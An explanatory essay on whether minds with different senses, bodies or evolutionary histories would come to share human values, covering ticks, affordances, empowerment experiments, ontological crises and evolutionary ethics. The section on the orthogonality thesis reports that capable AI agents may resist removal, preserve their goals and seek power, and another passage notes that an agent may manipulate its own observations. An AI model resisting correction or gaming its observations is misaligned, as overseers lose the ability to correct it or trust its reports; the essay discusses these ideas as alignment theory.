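# Would minds with different senses and bodies come to share human values?

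## The question and the ideas it rests on

Human values developed in creatures with eyes and hands, who get hungry, feel pain, raise children and live in groups. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have asked whether a mind with different senses and a different body would come to hold the same values. A value here is something an agent wants for its own sake and lets guide its choices. This differs from knowing what other people want, which a con artist may do very well without sharing their values.

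The Estonian-German biologist Jakob von Uexküll described an extreme case of a mind unlike ours, the female tick, in his 1934 book *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*. She is blind and deaf, but her skin is sensitive to light, which guides her to the tip of a twig, where she hangs. When a mammal passes below, the smell of butyric acid from its skin glands makes her let go. If she lands on something warm, she looks for a hairless spot, bores in and drinks. If not, she climbs back up and waits again. In experiments with artificial membranes, ticks drank any liquid that was the right temperature. After her one blood meal, she drops to the ground, lays her eggs and dies.

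A mammal's body produces hundreds of effects, but Uexküll counted only three that register with the tick: the smell, the touch of hair and the warmth of skin. Until a mammal comes near, the tick senses almost nothing in the forest. He reported that a zoological institute in Rostock had kept ticks alive for eighteen years without food.

Later research has found that ticks respond to more than three signals, but they still miss nearly everything in the forest. They also respond to the carbon dioxide in a host's breath, and Carr and Salgado (2019), in *Ticks home in on body heat*, showed that two American species sense warmth from a distance. They released ticks in the middle of a metre-long box with a warm plate at one end. The ticks headed for the plate, but not when foil over it blocked the radiant heat or when wax covered a tiny pit on their forelegs. Carr and Salgado estimate that a female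 of one species could detect an adult human from up to four metres away.

The tick may value nothing, if the physiologists Uexküll argued against were right and she is only a bundle of reflexes. If she does want something, it might be warmth or a full gut. She could not value blood as such, because she cannot tell it from any other warm liquid. Nor could she care about the deer's fear or its fawn, since nothing she can detect would let her pick out either one. Limits on what a creature can sense and do therefore seem to limit what it can care about. It is much less obvious that a mind able to perceive everything people perceive would care about what people care about.

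### Agents and their worlds

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effects of its actions and uses that feedback to adapt how it acts. A program that writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries another fix is an agent. Uexküll's tick is a borderline case. She climbs back up after landing on something cold, but nothing in his story suggests that she does it differently the next time.

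An observation is whatever reaches the agent from outside, such as the error message, and an action is whatever the agent does that can change things outside, such as running the code. For a language model that handles only text, both consist of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Such a model can receive a description of a cup but can't sense the cup itself. The description may leave out some information, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on how language-model agents differ from traditional ones. Many current models also take in images, which narrows the gap between reading about an object and sensing it but doesn't close it.

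Uexküll called the tick's part of the forest her *umwelt*, the ordinary German word for "environment". An umwelt includes both what an animal perceives and what it can do. Feiten (2022), in *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt*, points out that Uexküll sometimes used the word for the features of the surroundings that an animal's body lets it detect and act on, and sometimes for the animal's private experience. Only the first sense matters here, because researchers can study it from outside. A bee's umwelt, for instance, includes ultraviolet light but not red. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to neural networks, whose umwelt depends on their architecture, training data and training objective.

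The psychologist James Gibson looked at the same relation from the side of the environment. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, he coined the word "affordance" for what the environment offers a particular animal, whether good or bad. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, and since a child's knees are lower than an adult's, the same bench can be a seat for one and an obstacle for the other. Gibson insisted that all animals live in one world, though it offers them different things, and denied that each species lives in a private one. This gives different minds a common subject matter, which supports the expectation that they will end up agreeing. But it does not settle what they will want, since a bench affords sitting even to someone who would rather stand.

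Embodiment means having particular sensors, means of action and physical needs, in a physical or simulated world. A warehouse robot, for example, has a camera, a gripper and a battery that runs down. Every intelligent system has a body in the minimal sense that it has to run on something, as Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2022) observe in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*, their report on a Santa Fe Institute workshop. The hard question is whether the body makes any real difference to the mind.

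Grounding is the link between an agent's concepts and the perception, action or text from which it learned them. Millhouse and colleagues imagine two species of frog with much the same neural circuit, which detects flies in one species and ants in the other. The circuits produce similar signals, but the signal means "fly" in one frog and "ant" in the other because of how each animal lives and what it eats, so someone who examined only the circuit could not tell which it meant.

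### Three meanings of "convergence"

The claim that different minds will converge can mean at least three things, and switching between these meanings causes much confusion.

They may mean that the minds will come to share concepts, dividing up the world in the same way. Echolocation, sight and whiskers carry very different information, but Bosch and colleagues note that all three can reveal a solid object in the way, so a bat, a person and a rat might each have something like the concept of an obstacle. Researchers disagree about how much concepts would overlap. Some expect any capable learner to find the same useful summaries of the world, or "natural abstractions". Bosch and colleagues expect overlap only where two systems developed under similar constraints.

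Convergence may instead refer to means. Agents with quite different goals often have reason to seek the same useful things, such as money, electricity or more time. Convergence may also refer to values, when different minds come to want the same things for their own sake.

Minds can share concepts and means without sharing any values. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. We can add a warden who wants the turtles on one of its beaches to hatch. Both can have the concepts of sand, tide, egg and storm. Both need funds, boats and access to the beach, and each has reason to resist being removed from the island. They might work together for a while, but if the eggs get in the way of the count, the AI will dig them up. Better understanding would not stop it,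 because it could already know more about turtles than the warden does, and know exactly how much the warden minds. Their shared need for access makes the conflict worse because they need the same beach.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's sand-counter illustrates what he calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends.

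That thin definition lets Bostrom defend his thesis without denying that a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and feel moved by them, as some philosophers hold. An agent might plan superbly and still lack whatever else it needs to grasp moral truth. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at getting what he wants. Because the definition is so thin, however, the thesis implies little about minds that are rational in the fuller sense.

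The orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, according to Armstrong in *General Purpose Intelligence*, a paper written in its defence. An agent that wants above all to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long, and no agent could function well if it needed twenty years to look up its goal. With such cases set aside, Armstrong argues, a critic would have to believe that there is some goal that no capable agent could pursue, and that a well-funded human society could not build into a machine even with a million years to try. He finds that very hard to accept, and for most goals it is hard to accept.

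Bostrom pairs the thesis with a second one about convergence of means, which he calls instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. One is staying in existence, because an agent that still exists later can usually do more for its goal. Another is keeping the goal itself unchanged. Armstrong adds power, greater intelligence and the ability to cooperate, but he notes that an AI which cooperates only as a means would stop once cooperation no longer helped it achieve its goal. The body matters even for these shared aims, since people usually want to survive for its own sake, while Bostrom points out that software able to copy itself or switch bodies may have little reason to protect any one copy, so long as something carries on its goal.

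The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, not which are likely. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that it concerns logical possibility and does not mean that giving a superintelligent machine a chosen goal would be easy. Armstrong adds that real designers will aim at a narrow target among all possible goals, so for them the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone won't guarantee good ones. Estimating what a mind is likely to value requires some knowledge of where it came from. Bostrom would not be surprised if an evolved alien cared about food, injury and offspring, or if one from a social species resented free-riders. An AI copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. Language models fit neither description, so what they are likely to value depends a good deal on how developers make them.

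### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections. In the main stage, pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, and an algorithm adjusts the connections to reduce its errors. Pretraining takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but not yet very useful as an assistant.

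Developers then train the base model further. In fine-tuning, they give it a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Adapting a model to a new task typically takes minutes to hours, according to van Duijn and colleagues. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and training strengthens the behaviours that are rewarded. The reward can come from a second model trained to imitate human preferences, or from an automatic check. According to Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, fine-tuning on examples teaches form, tuning on preferences teaches taste, and reward from a program, such as a software test, teaches judgment. To turn the model into an agent, developers add code that lets it use tools and see the results.

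During training, the network forms representations, internal patterns that stand for something, without anyone writing them in by hand. In a network that processes images, the early layers may respond to edges and the deeper ones to whole faces.

All this makes a language model an unusual test of the question. It has no hunger or skin, but it formed its concepts from what people wrote about them. A child learns what "hot" means partly by touching hot things, while a text-only model learns it from other words. That may be enough for the model to share many human concepts. It is harder to say whether it also picks up human values, because predicting text well means predicting what a murderer would say as well as what a saint would. Developers mostly try to set the model's goals in the later stages of training, and critics call those methods shallow because they adjust behaviour without changing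 how the model perceives, acts or first formed its concepts. "Shallow" here does not mean that developers put little effort into these stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains in capability to training after the main stage.

### Whose values, and which views compete

"Human values" is a loose phrase. Armstrong lists saints, serial killers, firefighters and the many people who used to enjoy public executions, and concludes that the range of human motives is vast. Bostrom holds that all human minds form a small cluster among the minds that could exist, with Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill close together. Both can be right, because Armstrong compares humans with one another and Bostrom compares them with all possible minds.

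No machine could share the values of everyone on Armstrong's list. The question makes sense with a more modest standard, by which a mind shares human values if it gives real weight, for its own sake, to how life goes for people and other creatures that can suffer. The sand-counter and some humans fail this standard. A mind that meets it could still take either side in most human disagreements about politics, religion or how to weigh one person's good against another's.

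The main views about whether other minds would meet it are these, and a person could consistently hold several of them:

- Values depend on what an agent can sense and do, so a mind with a very different umwelt would come to want different things.
- Human morality reflects how humans happened to evolve, and intelligent creatures with another history could have ended up with another morality.
- Reason leads any sufficiently capable thinker to much the same moral conclusions, whatever its body.
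- Social life pushes agents that must live with one another towards cooperation, and in time towards caring about each other.
- A shared world gives capable minds shared concepts, which would make human values easier for a machine to learn and perhaps to adopt.
- Light training makes an already capable AI safe enough, whether or not its values ever converge with ours.

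## The view that values depend on what an agent can sense and do

An agent can respond only to differences it can sense. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), a paper on how machines might come to care about others, an agent never observes the underlying state of the world directly. It chooses what to do by applying a policy to what its sensors register. If two states of the world give it the same observations, its policy has the same input in both, so it makes the same choice or, if it chooses partly at random, chooses with the same odds.

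An agent can use everything it has observed so far, not only its latest observation, to distinguish between situations. Two closed doors may look identical, but someone who saw a dog go through the left one an hour ago can tell them apart. A more intelligent agent can also learn more from faint clues, such as fresh scratches on the left door. But if two situations match in every observation the agent has ever made, it can't treat them differently, however intelligent it is.

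Even opponents of this view can accept that what an agent can sense and do affects how it behaves. Its supporters also have to show how this affects what the agent wants.

### A sense for harm

Suppose an agent often comes across food and values each meal at 10. In 30% of cases, taking the food hurts someone, perhaps a creature feeding from the other side of a wall, and the agent values that harm at −20.

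If the agent can sense the other creature, it takes the food when the creature is absent and gains 10. When the creature is present, taking the food would make the agent 10 worse off, so it declines and gets nothing. The creature is absent 70% of the time, so the agent averages 0.7 × 10 = 7.

An agent with the same concerns but no way to sense the creature can't tell harmful meals from harmless ones. Taking the food is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 20) = 4 on average, which is better than going hungry, so the agent always takes it and hurts someone at three meals in ten. It would stop only if the harm happened more than half the time, and then it would have to refuse the harmless meals too.

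| Agent | Nobody there (70%) | Somebody there (30%) | Average, by its own count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares, can sense harm | takes it, +10 | declines, 0 | 7 |
| Cares, cannot sense harm | takes it, +10 | takes it, −10 | 4 |
| Does not care, can sense harm | takes it, +10 | takes it, +10 | 10 |

An observer could not tell the second agent from the third, but the second has the same values as the first. The example therefore shows only that a missing sense changes what an agent does.

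To reach a conclusion about values, the argument needs some account of where they come from. Suppose instead that neither agent starts out caring about anyone else. A trainer scores their meals, giving +10 when nobody gets hurt and −10 when somebody does, and each agent learns what to want from its scores. After trial and error, the agent that can sense the creature has two averages, +10 for harmless meals and −10 for harmful ones. The other agent can't tell these meals apart, so it has a single average of +4 for food. By the time the trainer leaves, the first agent has learned to avoid hurting others, while the second has learned to like food.

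That would be a difference in values if learned preferences can become things an agent wants for their own sake, as they seem to in people. Kaj Sotala, a researcher who has written about how minds form concepts, gives the example of a child whose parents praise it for sharing toys. After a while, the child keeps sharing even if the praise stops, because it now wants to share.

The second agent does receive its scores, so it may work out that some meals go wrong for a reason it cannot detect, and it may even start looking for that reason. But it would be interested in the creature behind the wall only as the cause of a bad score.

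### What a body lets an agent do

An umwelt also includes what an agent can do, which can be measured. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for what a bacterium surrounded by sugar, a high-ranking chimpanzee and a person with money in the bank have in common. They concluded that all three have more options than they would without the sugar, rank or money. They proposed that a drive towards situations with more options might serve any creature, whatever its body, and called their measure of these options "empowerment".

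Their definition borrows from information theory, which measures how much a sender can reliably get through to a receiver. The most that can get through is the channel capacity. Here the agent's actions are the sender and its own later observations are the receiver:

E = max I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of actions, and S is what the agent's sensors register at the end of it. The mutual information I(A; S) is the number of bits S carries about A. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions, because empowerment concerns what the agent could do rather than what it will do.

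Only influence that the agent can perceive counts. Klyubin and colleagues point out that a neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire at will, but the patient will never know about this power without perceiving its result.

When every action has a single certain outcome, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in their review *Empowerment*. Each extra bit means twice as many outcomes.

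An agent walking on a grid can stay put or step to one of the four neighbouring squares. In the open it has five possible outcomes after one move, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the steps and leave three outcomes, or 1.58 bits. A flying agent in open air can also go up or down, which makes seven outcomes, or 2.81 bits. If both agents seek empowerment, the walker will leave the corner for the middle of the floor. The flyer will also rise off the floor, because it has only six outcomes there.

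What an agent can sense also affects its empowerment. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper from the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv calculated an agent's empowerment over five moves on an endless grid containing a box. The agent can reach 61 squares in five moves, which gives it 5.93 bits. If it can push the box and see where the box ends up, the outcomes include the box's position as well as its own, and its empowerment rises as high as 7.79 bits close to the box, or about 221 distinguishable outcomes. An agent that can push the box but not see it has 5.93 bits everywhere, so on this measure it has no reason to go near the box, even though it can push it equally well.

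Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, ran the same control program in three simulated bodies. One could climb a step one block high, one couldn't climb, and one could fly. All three could rebuild their world, which was inspired by the game Minecraft, by picking up blocks and putting them down. The world was three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, and earth filled the bottom five layers. Before each action, the program tried 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions from each situation that action could lead to, counted the different places where they ended, and chose the action that led to the highest count.

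After 1,000 turns, the three worlds looked quite different. The climber had dug down and used the earth to build something like a staircase to the upper levels. The flyer had no use for blocks, so it had dug out the middle of the world and destroyed what it dug up. The agent that couldn't climb had mostly stayed where it was, because it couldn't have got out of a hole. Anyone who saw only the blocks could have worked out how each builder moved, much as an explorer who found Machu Picchu could tell from the stairs and doorways that humans had built it.

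Salge and colleagues also calculated how well each agent would do in the others' worlds. The climber and the flyer were each better suited to their own finished world than the other was. The researchers did not put two agents in one world together, but if they had, the flyer would probably have cleared away the climber's stairs.

This is good evidence that one motive can lead different bodies to want different surroundings, and even to get in each other's way. It is weaker evidence about living creatures, because the idea that animals behave as if they were seeking empowerment is a hypothesis, which Salge and colleagues describe as unsettled in their 2013 review. They also note that an agent driven by empowerment will not seek out a goal that leaves it with few options. People often do, for instance when they stay at home for years to look after a sick parent. The measure is still used, but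 often for other purposes. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses it to score how much influence a situation leaves a person who is acting alongside a robot, and states that it is not a model of what the person will do.

### When an agent gains a new sense

The agents discussed so far kept the senses and bodies they started with, but a machine's owners can add a sensor, or the machine may learn a better theory of the world. Two minds that agreed before such a change might disagree afterwards.

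In 2015 Sotala imagined a creature in a flat world where a rectangle marks off a forbidden area. The creature then notices that its world also has height. The old rule covered only length and width, so it doesn't determine whether the rectangle's walls go up forever or, if they stop, whether there is a roof or the creature may climb in over the top. Two creatures that agreed about every spot in the flat world could now disagree about whether flying over the rectangle is trespassing, even though neither has changed its mind about anything.

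Something like this happened when people invented aeroplanes. Owning land had meant owning an area, and now it mattered how far up the ownership went. Courts and legislators eventually decided that it stopped at a certain height. Sotala guesses that they reasoned from what people already cared about. A plane far overhead does the landowner no harm, and flying would be nearly impossible if pilots needed permission from everyone below. Some landowners probably cared more about controlling everything above their fields, and would have set a different limit.

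A new dimension often leaves existing values mostly unchanged. Small children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass until they are about five, but learning the difference disrupts few of their values because few depended on it. Sotala also considers a physicist who learns that location is not a basic feature of the world in quantum mechanics. The physicist does not conclude that it is safe to jump out of a sixth-floor window, because staying healthy still matters and the everyday idea of location is still the best guide to it.

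Sotala hopes that an AI could learn to reason the same way. Suppose its developers have trained it to stay inside a box, with "inside" defined in terms of classical physics, and it then learns quantum mechanics. If it cares about staying in the box in the ordinary sense, it will see that redefining "inside" does not change where it is. But Sotala has no precise account of how to make an AI care in that way.

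De Blanc (2011) treats this more formally in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology is an agent's model of what the world contains, and a crisis occurs when the agent replaces the model in which it defined its goal. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, where temperature means the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it is no longer clear what its goal refers to.

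One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's own observations, which stay the same when the model changes. But the agent may then manipulate its observations instead of changing the world. De Blanc therefore tries to translate the goal. Suppose U gives the value of each state in the old model, and φ maps each state of the new model to an old state, or to probabilities over several old states. The agent can then value a new state by translating it back with φ and applying U.

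To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that allow either model to be used in place of the other. If we translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict an action's effect there, and translate the result back, we should get nearly the same answer as if we had made the prediction in the new model. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations. A computer search adjusts the translations to minimize the mismatch.

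In the test case, the agent believes that a corridor has four positions, and it wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five positions. The best translation from ten runs of the search matched each old end with the same end of the new corridor, and treated the new middle position as equally likely to correspond to either of the two old inner ones. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

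The translation preserved the goal of standing at the right-hand end because the agent could see that end, but it would not preserve every goal. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same translation would give full value to the new second position and about half value to the middle one, so the agent would gain a preference for the middle that it never had before.

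De Blanc's method also assumes that the agent's sensors and means of action stay the same, and leaves open what to do when they change. So it handles a new theory about the same observations, but doesn't cover the new kind of observation that Sotala's flat creature has. There is still no general method for that case, and the airspace example suggests that the outcome will depend on what else the agent cares about.

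### Minai's argument from affordances

In *Bounded Alignment*, the computer engineer Ali Minai (2025) combines senses, actions and needs in one argument. He starts from a definition of general intelligence as an agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf, in almost any situation it meets there. He has in mind animals and future machines that would act and learn on their own for years.

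Minai argues that affordances depend on an agent's form, so each kind of agent has its own "affordance space", the whole range of things it could perceive and do in its environment. On this account, the agent builds its model of the world to fit that space and its own drives, and its preferences among the things it perceives, does and needs make up its values. A machine with general intelligence would have affordances and internal states very unlike ours, so Minai concludes that people and such machines will typically not have a common framework for agreeing on values, "any more than humans do with other animals".

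Minai supports this with the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1974 paper *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, which argued that a person can imagine how the world would seem to a human pretending to be a bat, but not how it seems to a bat. Minai thinks machines would be even stranger. They might have no relatives, might not age or die on anything like an animal's timescale, and could copy their own minds. Two machines with very different forms might not understand each other either.

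He concludes that we should give up on perfect agreement and aim for "bounded alignment", meaning that a machine's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. That is roughly what we expect of decent people and well-trained dogs. To achieve this, he would make machines more like animals and teach them ethics in stages, from the start of their training.

The comparison with animals supports Minai's argument less than it seems to. He concedes that we understand much of what animals want. We know why a bird flies off as we approach, or why a bee stings someone who swats at it, because we also run from danger and fight back. Flying is far outside what our bodies can do, but we share the bird's drive to stay alive. His examples therefore suggest that shared needs make another creature's motives intelligible, even when its senses and movements are very different from ours.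 Minai could still worry about machines, since they might have none of our needs, but that worry is about drives, and he would have to defend it separately.

Agents also probably do not need a common framework before they can agree on anything. *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents* (Mastrogiovanni, 2026) considers two agents that wait for a moving object to reach a hand-off point. One tracks the object's distance and speed, and might estimate that it is six metres away and moving at two metres a second. The other estimates only that three seconds remain. Neither uses the other's quantities, but both can work out a clock time. If they only need to act at the same moment, matching clock times are enough, even if both are a second late. If they need to be there when the object arrives, they could agree on a time and both miss it, so they need exactly one more measurement that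 ties them to the world, such as sight of a landmark, but still not a complete shared picture.

Mastrogiovanni proves this mathematically for two simple cases, both about coordination. In both, the agents already share a task, and Minai doubts that people and machines would share one. Still, the proof undermines the inference from "they represent the world differently" to "they cannot agree". A robot that represents a child as a patch of heat could agree with a parent about when to stop the car, whether or not it cared about the child.

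### Which concepts would differ

Minai treats the difference between human and machine minds as a single large gap. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist best known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, argued in 2024 that the difference varies with the type of concept. He expects an AI's concepts to match ours fairly well when they serve only to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised if it had a distinct thought for "electron". He expects less of a match for concepts that involve actions or affordances (what an agent can do with a thing). He expects the biggest differences in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on facts about the mind that uses them.

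Yudkowsky's example is the concept "easy to understand". A textbook is easy to understand only for a reader with a certain kind of brain, one that finds some kinds of thinking an effort. An AI might have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven methods works on them, or into those it can predict and those it can't. Yudkowsky allows that the human concept may still be general enough to have some counterpart in the AI.

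Yudkowsky regards human values as heavily reflective. People want to be happy, to avoid pain and to keep some control over their own futures, and each of these wants refers to the person who has it. If he is right, a machine's concepts will match ours best for things like electrons, where a mismatch would matter little, and worst for the things we most want it to get right.

About a year and a half later John Wentworth, who works on the idea of natural abstractions, replied that he agreed with much of this, including that an AI would not use "easy to understand" as people do. But he said "easy for a human to understand" is a different concept, which describes something in the AI's surroundings. He thought any mind that needs to predict people might find it useful, though he was not confident of that. The same could hold for other reflective concepts. An AI might have a good concept of what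 humans value and use it the way a biologist uses a concept of what bees are attracted to.

Wentworth added that developers could still use such a concept, provided they did not expect the AI to care about it automatically. He also thought that the first important uses of powerful AI would be in science and engineering, where reflective concepts matter less. Yudkowsky counts "corrigibility", the willingness of an AI to let people correct it, as a reflective concept. Wentworth doubted this because he suspected that one could describe corrigibility by what a corrigible AI does, without reference to how it thinks about itself.

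Yudkowsky and Wentworth disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky was asking which concepts an AI would use for its own thinking, and Wentworth was asking which it would need to predict us, so they could both be right. Both also doubt that today's training methods can reliably give an AI a chosen goal, even if it has the right concept. So neither thinks an AI would come to share human values just by sharing our concept of them.

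*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* disagrees with Yudkowsky about where the gap would open. The essay starts from the point that an agent's goals depend on its model of the world, so even a machine built to maximise paperclips needs a model with paperclips in it. It predicts that as an AI grew more capable, its theories would become strange, but everyday perceptual concepts such as "dog" or "table" would stay much the same, provided the AI had learned them properly. Physics has replaced its basic concepts several times since the ancient Greeks, while our concept of a dog has barely changed. An AI that overtook us in physics would probably go on replacing the basic concepts of physics, so on this account "electron" is one of the less secure examples of a concept it would share with us.

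The essay adds a third group, concepts that people invent for a purpose. Nobody would think of the concept "pawn" without wanting to play chess. An AI with its own projects would presumably invent many such concepts that we lack. Because the purpose comes before the concept, an AI's unfamiliar concepts may be evidence of unfamiliar goals it already has, and need not be the source of those goals.

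### What instruments and words can reach

People care about plenty of things they can't sense. Carbon monoxide has no colour or smell, but people put alarms for it in their homes because they want their families to live. An agent that already cares about something has a reason to look for ways to detect it.

The food example shows how much reason an agent can have to acquire a sense it lacks. The agent that cared about the harm but could not sense it averaged 4 per meal. With a perfect detector it would average 7, so it should be willing to give up to 3 per meal for one. An agent that lacked both the sense and the concern would give up nothing, since the detector would never change what it did. The two agents have different values even though they behave identically until someone offers them a detector.

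Like a detector, language can separate situations that look identical, as when a person says "there's someone behind that wall." A language model gets nearly all its information this way, and the text it learns from is full of people explaining what hurts them. The limits on sensing therefore restrict it much less than they restrict Uexküll's tick. They still apply to whatever people seldom put into words and to anything that leaves no trace in the model's input. In the grid experiments, an agent that couldn't see an immovable box could still have inferred that something was there because some of its moves failed, but it could never have found out about the box that slid away whenever it pushed.

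Most of the worked examples hold the agents' final values fixed, so they cannot show that final values would differ. The two caring agents at the start were both concerned about harm, and the climber and the flyer both wanted room to move. They differed in what they learned to do and which surroundings they found useful. These differences can be dangerous, for example to the climber if its stairs disappeared, but agents with the same final values can also harm each other, as when two humans who both love money ruin each other.

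The exception is the agent that learned from its scores to like food but never learned to mind harm. A detector would do little for that agent after the trainer had gone, because the agent would have no reason to want or heed one. So the view is most convincing as a claim about how an agent's values form. If an agent lacks a sense during that period, adding it later may not make up for its absence.

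For language models, the order is mostly reversed. Developers do most of their work on a model's goals after pretraining, when it has already been trained on a great deal of text about pain, fear and hunger. If a model ended up indifferent to harm, its senses would not be the cause, although it would still have no pain, fear or hunger of its own.

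## The view that human morality reflects how humans happened to evolve

People may care about one another because their ancestors survived by living in close groups. Senses alone can't explain it. Wolves and tigers both see, hear and smell well, but wolves feed pups that are not their own, while a tigress raises her cubs alone. The difference comes from how their ancestors lived. If human morality arose in a similar way, intelligent creatures with a different past could have ended up with a different morality.

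### Darwin's hive-bees

Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (1871), argued that any animal with strong social instincts would gain a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as ours. Such an animal would already enjoy company and feel some sympathy for its companions. As its memory improved, it would start to compare its past actions. Hunger is strong while it lasts but hard to recall after a meal, whereas the social instincts persist. An animal that snatched food from a friend would therefore feel bad once it was full. Language would then let the group tell its members how to behave, and habit would strengthen their obedience.

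Darwin did not expect every such conscience to resemble ours. If people were reared under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", as worker bees do. Mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. The word "reared" is a little misleading, because a human child brought up in a hive would still have human instincts. Lillehammer's *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man* notes that Darwin does not separate a creature's surroundings from its inherited psychology. The example works best if we imagine a species that evolved under those conditions.

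The bee-people would feel duty and remorse, as we do, but about different acts. This assumes that conscience gets its content from a creature's most lasting instincts. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick doubted that, and suggested in 1872 that "a superior bee" would look for a milder way to limit the population. Darwin replied that many human societies had limited theirs by killing baby girls. His reply is a fair answer to the view that intelligence alone makes a species gentle, but most societies now condemn infanticide, which is the kind of change Sidgwick had in mind.

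Darwin did not conclude that morality is an illusion. When the writer Frances Power Cobbe warned that his theory would be the death of virtue, he answered that the bees' instincts had developed for the good of their community. The good of the community was also his own standard of morality. Lillehammer observes that this standard makes it hard for Darwin to say what is wrong with infanticide in a human society that benefits from it.

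### Aliens who approve of what disgusts us

The philosopher Michael Ruse went further. Ruse (1984), in *Evolution and Morality*, argued that if we had evolved from cave-dwellers instead of savannah primates, we might feel morally bound to eat our children. He took the question to other planets in a 1985 essay, *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?*

Ruse's main premise is that evolution has no goal. Natural selection keeps whichever chance variations work at the time, so it was never heading towards human morality or any other. But a process without a goal can still produce the same result twice. Vertebrates and octopuses evolved camera-like eyes separately, because light behaves the same way for both. To show that morality could have turned out quite differently, Ruse would also need to show that social creatures share no problem that pushes them towards similar solutions.

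Ruse's own account of how morality began suggests that aliens do have one. He credits kin selection, in which genes for helping relatives spread because the relatives carry copies of the same genes, and reciprocal altruism, in which helping benefits the helper because others help in return. People who had to calculate these benefits each time would be slow and often wrong, so on Ruse's account evolution gave us the feeling that helping is simply right. He says there is strong evidence for both processes throughout the animal world. If so, they could well operate on Andromeda too, and aliens that live in groups might look after their relatives and return favours, even if their diet differs from ours.

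In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986), Ruse and the biologist Edward O. Wilson start from the more specific premise that moral thinking rests on "epigenetic rules", inherited biases in how a mind develops that make some choices come more easily than others. Each species gets its rules from its own genetic history, so intelligent species are likely to differ in their basic moral beliefs. An alien species might consider cannibalism, incest, killing parents or eating faeces highly moral.

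The best moral example for this view is incest between brothers and sisters. Children who live closely together before the age of about six seldom feel strong sexual attraction to each other later, even if they are unrelated, as with children who grew up together in Israeli kibbutzim. The children of siblings are more likely to be ill or die young, so natural selection favoured an aversion to sex between siblings, and many societies turned that aversion into a taboo without knowing any genetics.

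This is good evidence that a moral rule can grow out of an inherited bias. It is weaker evidence that the rule is unique to humans, because inbreeding harms many species that reproduce sexually, and many of them have some way of avoiding it. Aliens with similar genetics might well evolve an aversion to inbreeding, perhaps triggered by smell, though aliens that reproduced by budding would not need one.

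Most of the other examples are more shocking than important. Herodotus wrote of a people who ate their dead fathers and were horrified to hear that the Greeks burned theirs. Both peoples were honouring their parents. By the modest standard used here, a species could eat its dead and still share human values, provided it cared how life went for others. Killing healthy parents would be much harder to reconcile with that standard.

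Ruse and Wilson also conclude that there is no objective morality. The philosopher Sharon Street later developed this line of thought into a well-known argument against moral realism. Their claim about aliens does not depend on that conclusion because, as Ruse points out, even if an objective morality existed, evolution might have led us to believe in the wrong one.

### Why people wince at other people's pain

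In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider how kindness could have started. They offer what they call a decent guess about empathy, and add that the true story is probably messier.

In their account, early humans or their ancestors had to work out which of their companions were friends and which were about to betray them. Brains are very hard to predict, but each of these apes had a similar brain to use as a model. It could pretend to have another ape's wants and knowledge, and see what thoughts followed. But the pretence was never completely separate from the ape's own feelings. When we see someone drop a rock on their toe, we automatically imagine what they are feeling, and we wince because we feel some of the imagined pain ourselves.

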